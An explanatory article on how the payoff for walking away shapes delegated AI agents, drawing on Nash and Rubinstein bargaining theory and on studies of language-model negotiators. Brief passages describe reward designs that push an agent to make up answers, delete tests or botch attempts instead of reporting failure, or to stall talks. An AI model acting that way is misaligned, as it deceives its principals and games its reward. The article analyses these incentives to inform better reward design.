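# How the value assigned to walking away shapes the incentives of delegated AI agents

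## What is the payoff for walking away, and who sets it?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task for someone else, such as negotiating a price, answering customers' questions, repairing a program or booking a trip. The person or organisation it works for is the *principal*, and the agent is the *delegate*. A house owner and an estate agent have the same two roles, and economists developed much of the theory of delegation with human representatives in mind.

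Some tasks should end without a result. A seller may turn down every price the buyer can afford. A model may be unable to answer a question correctly. Deleting a failing software test may be the only way left to make it pass. The delegate then serves its principal best by leaving the negotiation, declining, or reporting that it could not answer or finish. Whether it does so depends on what that ending is worth to the delegate, compared with the alternatives. The *walk-away payoff* is the reward a delegate receives when it ends without a deal, an answer or a completed task.

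### The acceptance rule

A *reward* is a number that someone assigns to a task's outcome. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Outcomes are often uncertain, so the relevant quantity is *expected reward*, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A contract with an 80% chance of gaining 50 and a 20% chance of losing 150 has an expected reward of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10.

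Write w for the walk-away payoff. A delegate that maximises expected reward takes an option only if

expected reward of the option > w.

The contract above passes if w is 0 and fails if w is 20. The delegate can also keep negotiating, which has its own expected reward, so it leaves only when neither that reward nor the reward from the current offer exceeds w.

Real language models follow this rule loosely. Training pushes a model's habits in the direction the rule describes, but the model probably does not compute w before each move. A model that works from written instructions may misread or lose track of them. The rule still predicts which way a given w will shift a model's behavior, which is enough to reason about incentives.

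In their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury called the best thing a party can do if talks fail its *best alternative to a negotiated agreement*, or BATNA. For someone buying a bicycle, it might be the same model at another shop. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate cases from business-school courses, formally defines the BATNA as the highest value a party assigns to any of its outside options. A rational negotiator should reject any agreement worth less to it than that. According to the paper, a party may prefer to leave even when a deal is worth exactly as much as its BATNA, because a deal brings risk and effort and can affect its reputation.

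The BATNA belongs to the principal. Nothing guarantees that the w in the delegate's comparison is the same number.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Suppose the owner of a used camera asks an agent to sell it online. If no private buyer turns up, a dealer will buy it for $100.

The *true walk-away value* is what ending without a deal is worth to the principal. Here it is the dealer's $100.

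The *reservation value* is the worst deal that is still as good as no agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) define the reservation price in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. For the camera, the reservation price and the walk-away value are both $100, which is why people confuse the two. They differ when a deal has its own costs. If a private sale requires $15 in postage, the reservation price rises to $115 while the walk-away value stays at $100.

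The delegate's walk-away payoff is the reward the selling agent gets when it reports no sale. It could match the owner's position, or it could be a penalty for failure or a bonus for prudence. A developer can easily change it without affecting the dealer's offer.

Finally, there is the *baseline for measuring*, a number that an analyst subtracts in order to report results. Zhu and colleagues measure each side's surplus as its payoff minus its BATNA, add the two surpluses to get the "total pie", and report what share of the pie each side took. An analyst who later subtracted some other number would get a different league table from the same transcripts, and no negotiator would have behaved differently. (Research on side effects has a measuring baseline of its own, the state of the world had the agent done nothing.)

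A baseline used for measurement becomes dangerous when someone turns the score into a reward and subtracts the baseline from some outcomes but not others. *PieArena* subtracts each side's BATNA whether or not there is a deal, so a side that fails to agree receives its BATNA and has a surplus of zero. If a developer instead rewards the camera agent with the raw sale price and records a failed sale as 0 because no money came in, the agent will sell for $40, since the reward for failure is 0 when it should be 100.

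### Why zero is a decision

If a developer adds 5 to the reward for every possible ending, including no deal, the delegate compares reward + 5 with w + 5 and makes the same choices as before. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves its choices unchanged. But if the developer adds 5 only to the no-deal ending, the delegate accepts a deal only when reward > w + 5, so it now rejects deals with rewards above w but no higher than w + 5, which it used to accept.

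A constant added to every reward also cancels out in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The model attempts the same negotiation several times, eight in Bergemann and colleagues' experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the spread, and reinforces the attempts that came out above average. Adding a constant to all eight rewards raises the average by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. Changing only the reward for walking away can change which attempts are reinforced. If four attempts close a deal worth 0.1 and the other four walk away for a reward of 0, the average is 0.05 and training makes deals more frequent. Raising the reward for walking away to 0.2 raises the average to 0.15, so training makes walking away more frequent, even though the deals are still worth 0.1.

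Their reward also contains a constant of this kind. A model can earn up to 1.5 points for well-formed commands and consistent bargaining, whether or not it reaches a deal, plus up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. A model with flawless form gets the 1.5 points if it walks away and also if it makes a deal, so they don't affect which it should choose, because a walk-away payoff is high or low only relative to the payoffs from the available deals.

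So "zero for no deal" has no fixed meaning until one knows which deal scores zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, train a buyer whose reward for a deal is

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|.

A purchase at exactly the budget scores 0, as does quitting or running out of turns, so the buyer's threshold for walking away is its budget. That is correct if the principal would be indifferent between buying at that price and walking away, but many budgets are only spending caps. A buyer with a $50 budget who can get the same article elsewhere for $42 has a reservation price of $42, but an agent with this reward would still score higher by paying $47 than by quitting.

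The cancellation also depends on when the constant is added. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider a constant added at every *step*. The best behaviour stays the same if all attempts have the same length, because each total shifts by the same amount. But if an agent can stop early, longer attempts collect the constant more often. In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gains 1 point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever.

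A per-step penalty implicitly raises the payoff for walking away relative to continuing, because walking away usually ends the task early. If a negotiating agent loses 1 point per turn, a deal worth 7 points that takes ten turns nets −3, while quitting on the second turn nets −2, so the agent quits. That is the right choice if the penalty matches what the principal really loses each turn, but if the developer added it only to keep conversations short, the agent has abandoned a good deal.

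### What a wrong value costs

If we measure payoffs in the camera example as gains over the dealer's $100, walking away is worth 0 to the owner. Three selling agents value each offer exactly as the owner does and differ only in their payoff for walking away.

| Offer | Worth to the owner | Agent with w = 0 | Agent with w = −30 | Agent with w = +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | −40 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
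| $75 | −25 | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| $95 | −5 | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| $105 | +5 | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
| $115 | +15 | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
| $130 | +30 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The entries in bold are mistakes. The agent at −30 accepts deals that cost the owner up to 30, because its penalty for walking away would be worse. The agent at +20 turns down deals worth 1 to 19. Each agent's errors all lie between its own walk-away payoff and the true walk-away value. Outside these ranges, the three agents agree.

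The owner's loss depends on how many offers fall inside the gap. Suppose the offers come one at a time, take it or leave it, with values spread evenly from −50 to +50. The agent with w = 0 earns the owner 12.5 per offer on average, the agent at +20 earns 10.5 and the agent at −30 earns 8. The loss grows with the square of the gap, because a wider gap adds more mistakes and the added ones are the largest. A small error in w therefore reduces the owner's earnings only slightly in this setting.

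But if every offer on the market is worth more than 20, all three agents behave identically, and no one can tell from their sales records which of them has the wrong w. A test therefore has to include cases where the agent should walk away. Bergemann and colleagues draw the two sides' limits at random, so that in about 35% of cases the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum and any deal hurts at least one side. The no-agreement payoff affects both whether an agent accepts a deal and the terms of the deals that go through. The Nash solution in bargaining theory describes the effect on terms.

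### Who sets the number

A contract usually sets a human delegate's payoff for walking away. An estate agent might earn a 3% commission on a sale and nothing for an unsold house, while the owner values keeping the house at $400,000. Accepting an offer of $350,000 would earn the agent $10,500 and cost the owner $50,000. The agent's walk-away payoff is zero, the same as the well-behaved camera agent's, but it is still too low because the commission never turns negative when the sale is bad for the owner. The agent's only financial reason to wait is the hope of a better offer later.

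For a trained model, the developer sets the payoff for walking away in the reward function, and developers working on nearly the same problem have written different reward functions. Liu and colleagues assign 0 for no deal, a negative reward for a completed purchase over budget, and −1 as soon as the buyer proposes a price over budget. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses 0 for no deal and −1 for a violation such as selling below cost. Its seller faces three buyers, so walking away from one is worth whatever the other two may still pay, and the 0 applies only when the whole episode ends without a sale.

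In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) give their seller a score between 0, for its worst feasible contract, and 1, for its best, and −0.3 for no deal. By design, the seller has "no outside option", and any contract scores higher than no deal. It has no command for quitting, so it can end without a deal only if the talks last until the twelfth round, when a small penalty for long conversations lowers its score to −0.35. Tabacof and Joglekar fixed these constants before training and never tuned them. Whether −0.3 is too low depends on what a lost sale would cost the company. The penalty can't cause the seller to accept a bad contract if every feasible contract is profitable, but if some lose money, the seller has a reason to sign those too.

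A prompt can set the payoff for walking away without any training. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two language-model agents bargain over a single item, and their instructions include the sentence "No trade gives you payoff 0." The instructions also rule out any additional reward for reaching agreement, which is useful because earlier training may have left a model biased toward agreement.

A system's prompt and its training reward can conflict. In the bargaining game that Bergemann and colleagues define, no agreement is worth 0 and a deal beyond one's reservation price is worth minus infinity, so their system prompt prohibits such losing deals. But the part of the training reward that depends on the outcome is 0 for both walking away and a losing deal, so it gives the agent no incentive to prefer walking away. Bergemann and colleagues point out this flaw themselves.

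Human ratings also set a walk-away payoff, often without anyone writing it down. Developers train many chat models on people's judgements of their answers, so the typical rating of "I can't answer that" becomes the reward for ending without an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate correct answers, invented ones and refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A short explanation raised that to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. A developer who trained a model directly on these satisfaction scores would reward it more for inventing an answer than for declining. But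 the participants had nothing at stake, and someone who had acted on a false answer might rate it differently.

Behaviour on real platforms shows a similar but less uniform pattern. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) searched public chat logs for near-identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the thirteen cases that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for ordinary responses. None of these figures measures the true walk-away value. If a user asks for help with something harmful and leaves after a refusal, the operator may have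 got the outcome it wanted, but a reward based on votes or retention would count this as a loss.

Often nobody deliberately chooses the payoff for walking away. A developer who gives a coding agent 1 point when all the tests pass, and writes no rule for other endings, has set that payoff to 0 by omission. An honest report that the task is impossible then earns the same as a botched attempt. An attempt with a 1% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.01, which is more than the agent gets for walking away, regardless of any damage the attempt might do.

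## How does the no-agreement payoff change the terms an agent obtains?

When offers are take-it-or-leave-it, as in the camera example, the walk-away payoff determines only which ones an agent accepts. If the two sides haggle, what each side gets without a deal can also change the price. In bargaining theory, the size of this effect depends heavily on whether a party receives that payoff while talks continue, when they break down by accident, or only by leaving for good.

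For example, a seller has an item that is worth nothing to them and 100 to the buyer. A sale at price x gives the seller x and the buyer 100 − x, so the two have 100 to divide. Both sides know all the numbers.

### Nash's solution

Economists long put the outcome of such a negotiation down to a vague "bargaining ability", according to a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash gave a definite answer. He described a bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs the parties could agree on and the *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs (d1, d2) they receive if they never agree. He then listed axioms that a reasonable agreement should meet:

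- **Efficiency:** no other possible agreement is better for both.
- **Symmetry:** if the two positions are interchangeable, the payoffs are equal.
- **Invariance to rescaling:** changing the zero point or the units of one party's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing agreements the parties would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

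Only one agreement meets all four. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement,

(x − d1) × (100 − x − d2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x − d1 = 100 − x − d2, so the two gains are equal, and

x = (100 + d1 − d2) / 2.

The seller gets its no-agreement payoff, d1, plus half of the surplus. If neither side gets anything without a deal, the surplus is 100 and the price is 50. If the seller gets 40 without a deal and the buyer still gets nothing, the surplus falls to 60 and the price rises to 40 + 30 = 70.

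The disagreement payoffs are subtracted because of the rescaling axiom, as Ray and Vohra (2024) point out in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*. If we measure the seller's payoff from 40 instead of from 0, the two sides have a surplus of 60 to divide, and by symmetry each gets 30 of it.

Each extra point in the seller's disagreement payoff raises the price by half a point, and each extra point in the buyer's lowers it by half a point. Equal increases on both sides cancel. (It follows that a party can also gain by making disagreement worse for the other side.)

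Nash's payoffs are utilities, which reflect attitudes to risk, so the 50–50 split assumes that both sides value each unit of money equally. If the buyer's utility is the square root of its money, the price rises from 50 to about 67, because the buyer has less to gain from holding out for a larger share. An AI agent whose reward flattens out at high profits would be in the same position as this buyer.

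Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last axiom in 1975. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. When the parties divide 100, this matches Nash's solution, because either side could at best get the whole surplus. The two solutions can differ when the possible agreements favor one side, as when a rule forbids prices below 50. Nash's price stays at 50, because the rule only removes agreements the parties would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky price is about 67, because the seller could gain up to 100 and the buyer only 50. If the seller's disagreement payoff then rises to 40, Nash's price becomes 70 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky price about 73.

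Both prices went up, consistent with a general result. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that under the best-known solutions, raising one party's disagreement payoff while holding the others fixed raises that party's payoff. Bossert lists among these the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone equal gains. So the direction of the effect doesn't depend on Nash's axioms, though its size does.

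The benefit of a higher no-agreement payoff depends on everyone having to consent. In research summarised by the University of Nottingham, Miller, Montero and Vanberg studied groups that can decide by majority. Under unanimity, the amount a party obtains always rises with its no-agreement payoff. Under any weaker rule, that amount either falls throughout or rises at first and then falls, because the others do better by leaving out a partner who requires more to agree. An agent negotiating in a group without a unanimity rule can therefore lose by having a good alternative.

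### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Nash's axioms single out an agreement without describing how the parties reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the haggling itself:

1. The seller proposes a price.
2. The buyer accepts, which ends the game, or refuses.
3. After a refusal a round passes, and the buyer proposes a price.
4. The seller accepts or refuses, and so on without limit.

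Each round of delay reduces the value of any deal, multiplying it by a *discount factor* δ slightly below 1. A patient party has a δ close to 1.

Almost any price could be the outcome if the parties believed each other's threats. A seller that convinced the buyer it would refuse anything below 90 would get 90. But once the buyer has offered 60, refusing may hurt the seller, and the buyer can foresee this. To exclude threats that a party would not carry out, Rubinstein looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which following the plan is in each party's own interest at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches.

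With equally patient parties the solution takes two lines. Call the proposer's share P. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets P then, which is worth δP now. So the proposer has to offer δP, and has no reason to offer more:

P = 100 − δP, so P = 100 / (1 + δ).

The parties agree on the first offer. At δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 52.6 and the responder 47.4, and at δ = 0.99 they get 50.3 and 49.7. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches the even one that Nash's formula gives for d = (0, 0).

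Small differences in patience can change the split a lot. Under the general formula, which Osborne (2018) derives in his lecture *ECO2030*, the first proposer gets a fraction (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2) of the total. If the seller's discount factor is 0.99 and the buyer's is 0.98, a seller who proposes first gets 67 of the 100. Both parties are very patient, but each round of delay reduces the value of the buyer's payoff by 2% and the seller's by 1%.

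### Breakdown, delay and leaving for good

Players in this game receive nothing if they fail to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) uses alternating offers to work out how a bargaining model should include no-agreement payoffs. It studies two reasons to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will collapse. As either reason becomes very weak, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, if the analyst has chosen the right disagreement point.

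Suppose delay costs nothing, but after each refusal there is a 1% chance that an outside event makes the talks collapse, perhaps because the buyer's employer cancels the purchase. If they collapse, the seller gets 40 and the buyer gets 0. In equilibrium, the price is 70.2 if the seller makes the first offer and 69.8 if the buyer does. Nash's formula with d1 = 40 gives 70.

A payoff the seller would receive only after an unlikely collapse can move the price by 20 because the loss from refusing an offer is just as unlikely. At a price of 50, the seller would lose 10 in a collapse and the buyer would lose 50, so the seller risks less by refusing and can hold out for more. At 70, each would lose 30, so neither has an advantage.

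Payoffs that a party receives *while talks continue* work in the same way. The survey's example is a strike, where the disagreement point is what the workers and the firm each receive while it lasts. In our example, suppose the seller can rent the item out for 0.40 per round until it is sold. With δ = 0.99, renting it out forever would be worth 0.40 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. A seller who makes the first offer gets 70.2 again, because the rent offsets part of the loss from each round of waiting.

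Now suppose the seller can get 40 only by ending the talks and selling elsewhere, which is called an *outside option*. In the alternating-offers game, a patient seller still gets 50, as if the option did not exist. An option worth 60 raises the price to 60. Nash's formula would give 70 and 80 in these two cases if the outside option were entered as the no-agreement payoff, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note is common in models of wage negotiations.

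To see why, ask which threats to leave the buyer should believe. A seller who expects about 50 from further talks would lose 10 by leaving for 40. The buyer knows this and can ignore the threat. With an option of 60 the seller really would leave rather than accept 50, so the buyer has to match it. The buyer doesn't have to beat it, because a seller who already has an offer of 60 gains nothing by going elsewhere. For patient, equal parties, the price is therefore

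x = max(50, outside option).

Under what economists call the *outside option principle*, the option to walk away sets a floor under the price but does not affect a price already above it. If both sides would get more by walking away than from any deal, they do not agree.

Suppose the camera's owner has no further use for it, the dealer's $100 is always available, and one private buyer would pay up to $240. If the owner and buyer split the surplus over the dealer's offer equally, the price is $170. Under the outside option principle, the price is $120, half of the full $240, and the dealer's offer would change the price only if it were above $120.

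Real negotiations often combine these cases. If the parties are impatient and also face a risk of breakdown, the breakdown payoff counts only in part. Under the survey's formulas, a breakdown payoff of 40 has a weight of one half when the rate of breakdown equals the rate at which both parties discount the future. It then acts like a disagreement payoff of 20, and the price is 60. An outside option would have to exceed 60 to have any effect.

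The principle also affects how to read negotiation benchmarks. As the previous section described, Zhu and colleagues score each side by its share of the surplus above both sides' BATNAs. If the seller's BATNA is an outside option of 40 and the buyer has none, two patient and perfectly rational negotiators would settle at 50. The seller would score 10 out of 60, or 17%, and the buyer 83%. That gap comes from the scoring rule, not from a difference in skill. Having every model play both roles would even out the gap.

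### Where the floor gives way

The result depends on when a party can leave. In the standard version, a party may leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. If the seller can instead leave as soon as the buyer refuses the seller's offer, it can threaten to do so when it makes the offer. According to the survey, the game then has several equilibria, and the threat is credible in only some of them. The economist Avner Shaked, who found this, had in mind markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. Software agents that can send an offer and close the connection seem closer to that telephone market than to a bazaar.

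The camera dealer's $100 was a fixed price, but a seller whose outside option is a second buyer has to bargain there too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who chooses in each round which of two buyers to talk to. Suppose the buyers value the item at 100 and 60. The outside option principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 60. This is what happens if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, but any price from 50 to 100 is possible if it can depend on them.

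The price can be below 60 when the seller nearly always returns to the buyer who has just refused. That buyer has little fear of losing the item to the rival, so the rival's presence no longer pushes the price up. It can be above 60 when a refusal by the buyer who values the item at 100 leads the seller to spend several rounds in fruitless talks with the buyer who values it at 60. The higher-value buyer pays more to avoid that delay.

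Abreu and Manea restore the principle by excluding both patterns. They require that a failed negotiation not make a sale to the same buyer much more likely, and that the seller not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. A sensible seller would plausibly meet both conditions, but a trained model may not. A model that keeps returning to the last buyer it spoke to, just because that conversation is the most recent text in its context, would weaken its own outside option.

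Ray and Vohra find a similar difference between payoffs that are subtracted and payoffs that only set a floor, but they start from axioms instead of modelling offers. In their theory, groups of players can threaten to break away from a larger negotiation. They add one axiom to versions of Nash's axioms and prove that disagreement payoffs are subtracted before the division, whereas a group's threat only rules out agreements that would leave all its members worse off than breaking away.

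### What human bargainers do

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle against the conventional practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). They based their strategic prediction on an alternating-offers game in which a bargainer can leave for an outside option. For our seller with an option of 40, the strategic prediction would be 50 and the conventional one 70, a gap large enough to detect easily in an experiment. They found that the strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

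An even split is also what many people consider fair. If subjects with a modest outside option settle at 50, they may have worked out that the threat to leave is empty, or they may prefer equal shares. Only options worth more than half the total can distinguish these explanations, and even then a subject could reach 60 simply by splitting evenly unless someone would rather leave.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, studied disagreement payoffs, which subjects received if they failed to agree. Subjects faced changing opponents and knew the total to be divided and both disagreement payoffs, which the experimenters drew at random for each game. Some played a *Nash demand game*, in which both sides simultaneously name the amount they want and get only their disagreement payoffs if their demands together exceed the total.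 Others bargained without a set procedure.

Subjects responded about half as much as theory predicts to changes in both their own disagreement payoff and their opponent's. In our example, raising the seller's disagreement payoff from 0 to 40 should raise the price from 50 to 70, but with half the predicted response the price would rise only to about 60. The shortfall appeared in both games and in early and late rounds, and it persisted under moderate changes in the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models of self-interested bargainers can't explain it, even with risk aversion, but that a model in which people also care about the other side's payoff can.

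When an agent bargains with people, its principal's disagreement payoff will therefore probably improve the terms less than Nash's formula suggests. Whether this is also true when the other party is an AI system depends on how much that system has learned human fairness norms from its training data.

Another experiment showed how people can lose the surplus altogether. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Proulx and colleagues, 1998) describes a game in which two players move simultaneously. One claims a share of a cake, and the other either claims a share or opts out for a fixed payment, which leaves the first player with nothing. If both make claims that add up to less than the cake, each gets their claim plus half the remainder. If the claims add up to more than the cake, both get nothing.

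If the cake is 100 and opting out pays 40, a first player who claims 70 leaves at most 30 for the other, who does better to opt out, and 60 is lost. But a cautious claim gives money away if the other player would have settled for less. Subjects often failed to reach efficient outcomes. Players in this game have to guess each other's claims, so a hard bargainer who guesses wrong drives the other side out. The buyer in Rubinstein's game avoids this by offering exactly the lowest price the seller will accept, which the buyer can see.

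### The same reward, paid at different times

A developer who writes a negotiating agent's reward function also chooses when the agent receives its reward for not agreeing. The table shows the price theory predicts for our seller when the buyer gets nothing without a deal. These predictions assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and that delay reduces those payoffs little or not at all.

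| When the seller collects the payoff | Payoff 0 | Payoff 40 | Payoff 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit by bit while talks continue (total value) | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| On an accidental collapse of the talks | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| On leaving for good | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| At a fixed deadline, if the buyer makes the last offer | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| At a fixed deadline, if the seller makes the last offer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

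The results in the deadline rows come from reasoning backwards from the last offer. Whoever makes that offer needs to give the other side only what it would get without a deal. If neither side loses anything by waiting, both can foresee this from the start, and Osborne shows that the last proposer then takes everything when both would get zero without a deal. A reward the agent gets if the deadline passes without a deal therefore improves its terms point for point if it receives the last offer, and doesn't change them if it makes that offer.

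Experiments on language models sometimes create these conditions. In one treatment of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models conducted 540 supply-chain negotiations, with a cap of ten rounds and zero profit for no deal. The experimenters removed the discount factor from the payoff calculation and all mention of patience and time pressure from the prompts. This eliminated the discounting that produces Rubinstein's even split but kept the deadline. The negotiators also held private information, so the last-offer result is only a benchmark for this treatment.

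Suppose a developer wants the agent to behave as though failing to reach a deal were worth 40. A reward of 40 for quitting makes the agent reject prices below 40 and leaves the theoretical price at 50. A reward of 0.40 for every round without agreement, at δ = 0.99, has the same total value if the talks never end, but it raises the theoretical price to 70. It also gives the agent a reason to stall. Two ideal bargainers would settle at once, so the agent would never collect the reward, but against a stubborn or confused opponent it could collect the reward every round while its principal got nothing. The per-round reward makes sense if the principal earns something during the talks, like the owner who rents the item out. If the principal has a standing offer from a dealer instead, the reward should be for quitting.

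The buyer's concession in the 70 case also depends on the buyer knowing about the reward, or learning about it from the agent's behaviour. Against a buyer who knows nothing, the agent merely refuses more offers. (Giving a delegate a payoff that its principal doesn't share raises further questions, which the next section takes up.)

Penalties for delay also affect terms, and a fixed penalty per round can have an extreme effect. In Rubinstein's model with fixed costs, the party that makes the first offer gets the whole 100 if it loses less per round than the other side. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the other side loses in one round. An agent that loses 3 points per round and makes the first offer to an opponent that loses 1 would therefore get 1 point out of 100.

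A reward for quitting limits how much a delay penalty can worsen an agent's terms. If the same agent can leave for 40, the opponent has to offer at least 40 to keep it in the talks, and the agent gets 41 when it makes the first offer. So an agent with a delay penalty needs an accurate payoff for quitting even more than a patient agent does, because the patient agent's terms would have stayed above that payoff anyway.

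Many training setups give the same reward for more than one kind of ending. Liu and colleagues' buyer, for example, gets 0 whether it quits or runs out of turns. Raising that reward would raise the value below which the agent quits, but would also change what it can hold out for as the last turn approaches. A developer who wants only the first effect has to give the two endings separate rewards.

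## Who gains when the delegate's walk-away payoff differs from the principal's?

In the previous section's main example, a seller who would get 40 without a deal sold an item for 70 to a buyer who valued it at 100. Now suppose the seller would get nothing without a deal, but sends a delegate that values no deal at 40. The buyer faces the same opponent as before, so Nash's formula again gives a price of 70. If the delegate had valued no deal at 0, as the seller does, the price would have been 50. The seller therefore gains 20 from the mismatch, and the buyer loses 20.

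A mismatch in the other direction costs the owner money. If the delegate values no deal at −30, perhaps because it expects a penalty for failing, the same formula gives a price of 35. The deal is still good for this owner, as any price above 0 would be, but the buyer is 15 better off.

### Tying the delegate's hands

An inflated walk-away payoff works as a commitment, a tactic that the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that the limit is $16,000. The buyer can't prove this just by saying it, so makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to the buyer, who would therefore walk away. A seller who can see the bet and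 prefers $16,000 to no sale accepts $16,000, and the buyer never has to pay the $5,000.

According to Schelling, a delegate can provide this kind of commitment in two ways. The principal can give it instructions that nobody can change in time, as when a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. Or the principal can choose a delegate with incentives of its own. A driver who threatens to sue after a car accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company has a reputation to protect in later cases, so its threat is more believable. A delegate that gets more from walking away than its principal does is another example of the second way.

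To give a human delegate those incentives, the owner in our example would have to pay for them, for instance by promising the delegate 40 whenever talks fail. A developer can put 40 into an AI delegate's reward function without paying anyone, so the tactic is much cheaper with AI delegates. The timing of the payoff still matters, because under the outside option principle, a reward that the delegate collects only by quitting must exceed 50 to raise the price.

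The tactic also fails if the other side can get the commitment cancelled. Schelling's seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. An AI delegate that has to ask its owner about exceptions is similarly vulnerable, because the other side can wait for it to ask.

### When both sides do it

The buyer can also send a stubborn delegate. The table shows the shares that Nash's formula gives for different walk-away payoffs assigned to the two delegates, with the seller's share listed first. In every case, both principals would actually get nothing without a deal.

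| | Buyer's delegate at 0 | Buyer's delegate at 40 | Buyer's delegate at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate at 0** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 | 20, 80 |
| **Seller's delegate at 40** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Seller's delegate at 60** | 80, 20 | 60, 40 | no deal |

If both choose 40, the split goes back to 50–50 and neither gains anything. If both choose 60, no price satisfies both delegates, so the principals lose the whole 100.

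The seller's best choice depends on the buyer's. If the buyer's delegate has a walk-away payoff of 40, the seller does best with a delegate at 60, the highest payoff that still allows a deal. In general, each principal wants the two payoffs to add up to exactly 100, with its own delegate's share as large as possible. Choosing delegates is therefore a game of competing demands, much like the Nash demand game in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments. Any pair of payoffs that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium. The pair (100, 100) is also an equilibrium, though it never produces a deal, because a principal who lowers its delegate's payoff alone still gets nothing.

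Moving first helps, because once the buyer sees that the seller has fixed a payoff of 80, the buyer can do no better than choose 20 or less. But Schelling also considered bargainers who commit by letter, each signing before the other's letter arrives, and they can end up bound to incompatible positions. Two companies that train negotiating agents separately and then release them are in much the same situation.

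Uncertainty about the other side reduces the temptation to raise a delegate's walk-away payoff, but doesn't remove it. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer's delegate is equally likely to have any walk-away payoff from 0 to 100. If the seller gives its own delegate a walk-away payoff of 0, the delegate always reaches a deal, at an average price of 25. The seller does best by setting that payoff at about 33. A third of the negotiations then fail, but the seller's average payoff, counting failures as zero, rises to 33.

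In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models bargaining in which backing down from a demand reduces a bargainer's payoff. He finds that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, although the model also has equilibria with delay.

### What principals choose in formal models

Economists have studied several versions of this game, which differ in what a principal can choose about the delegate. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979) fixed the payoffs from disagreement at zero and let each bargainer misreport its attitude to risk. As Segendorff (1998) explains in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, each side does best to claim that it is indifferent to risk, whatever the other side claims. The buyer in the previous section paid 67 instead of 50 because its utility was the square root of its money. It could get the price back to 50 by sending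 a delegate whose utility equals the amount of money. Crawford and Varian's bargainers can't claim to enjoy risk, so both claim to be indifferent to it and they split equally. A walk-away payoff has no comparable limit below the full 100.

In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, Jones (1989) studied two parties who each choose a negotiator in advance. The negotiators divide two goods under Nash's solution, again with disagreement payoffs of zero. According to Segendorff's summary, delegation can never leave both principals better off than if they had bargained themselves. This makes sense because the principals would already reach an efficient agreement in person under Nash's solution.

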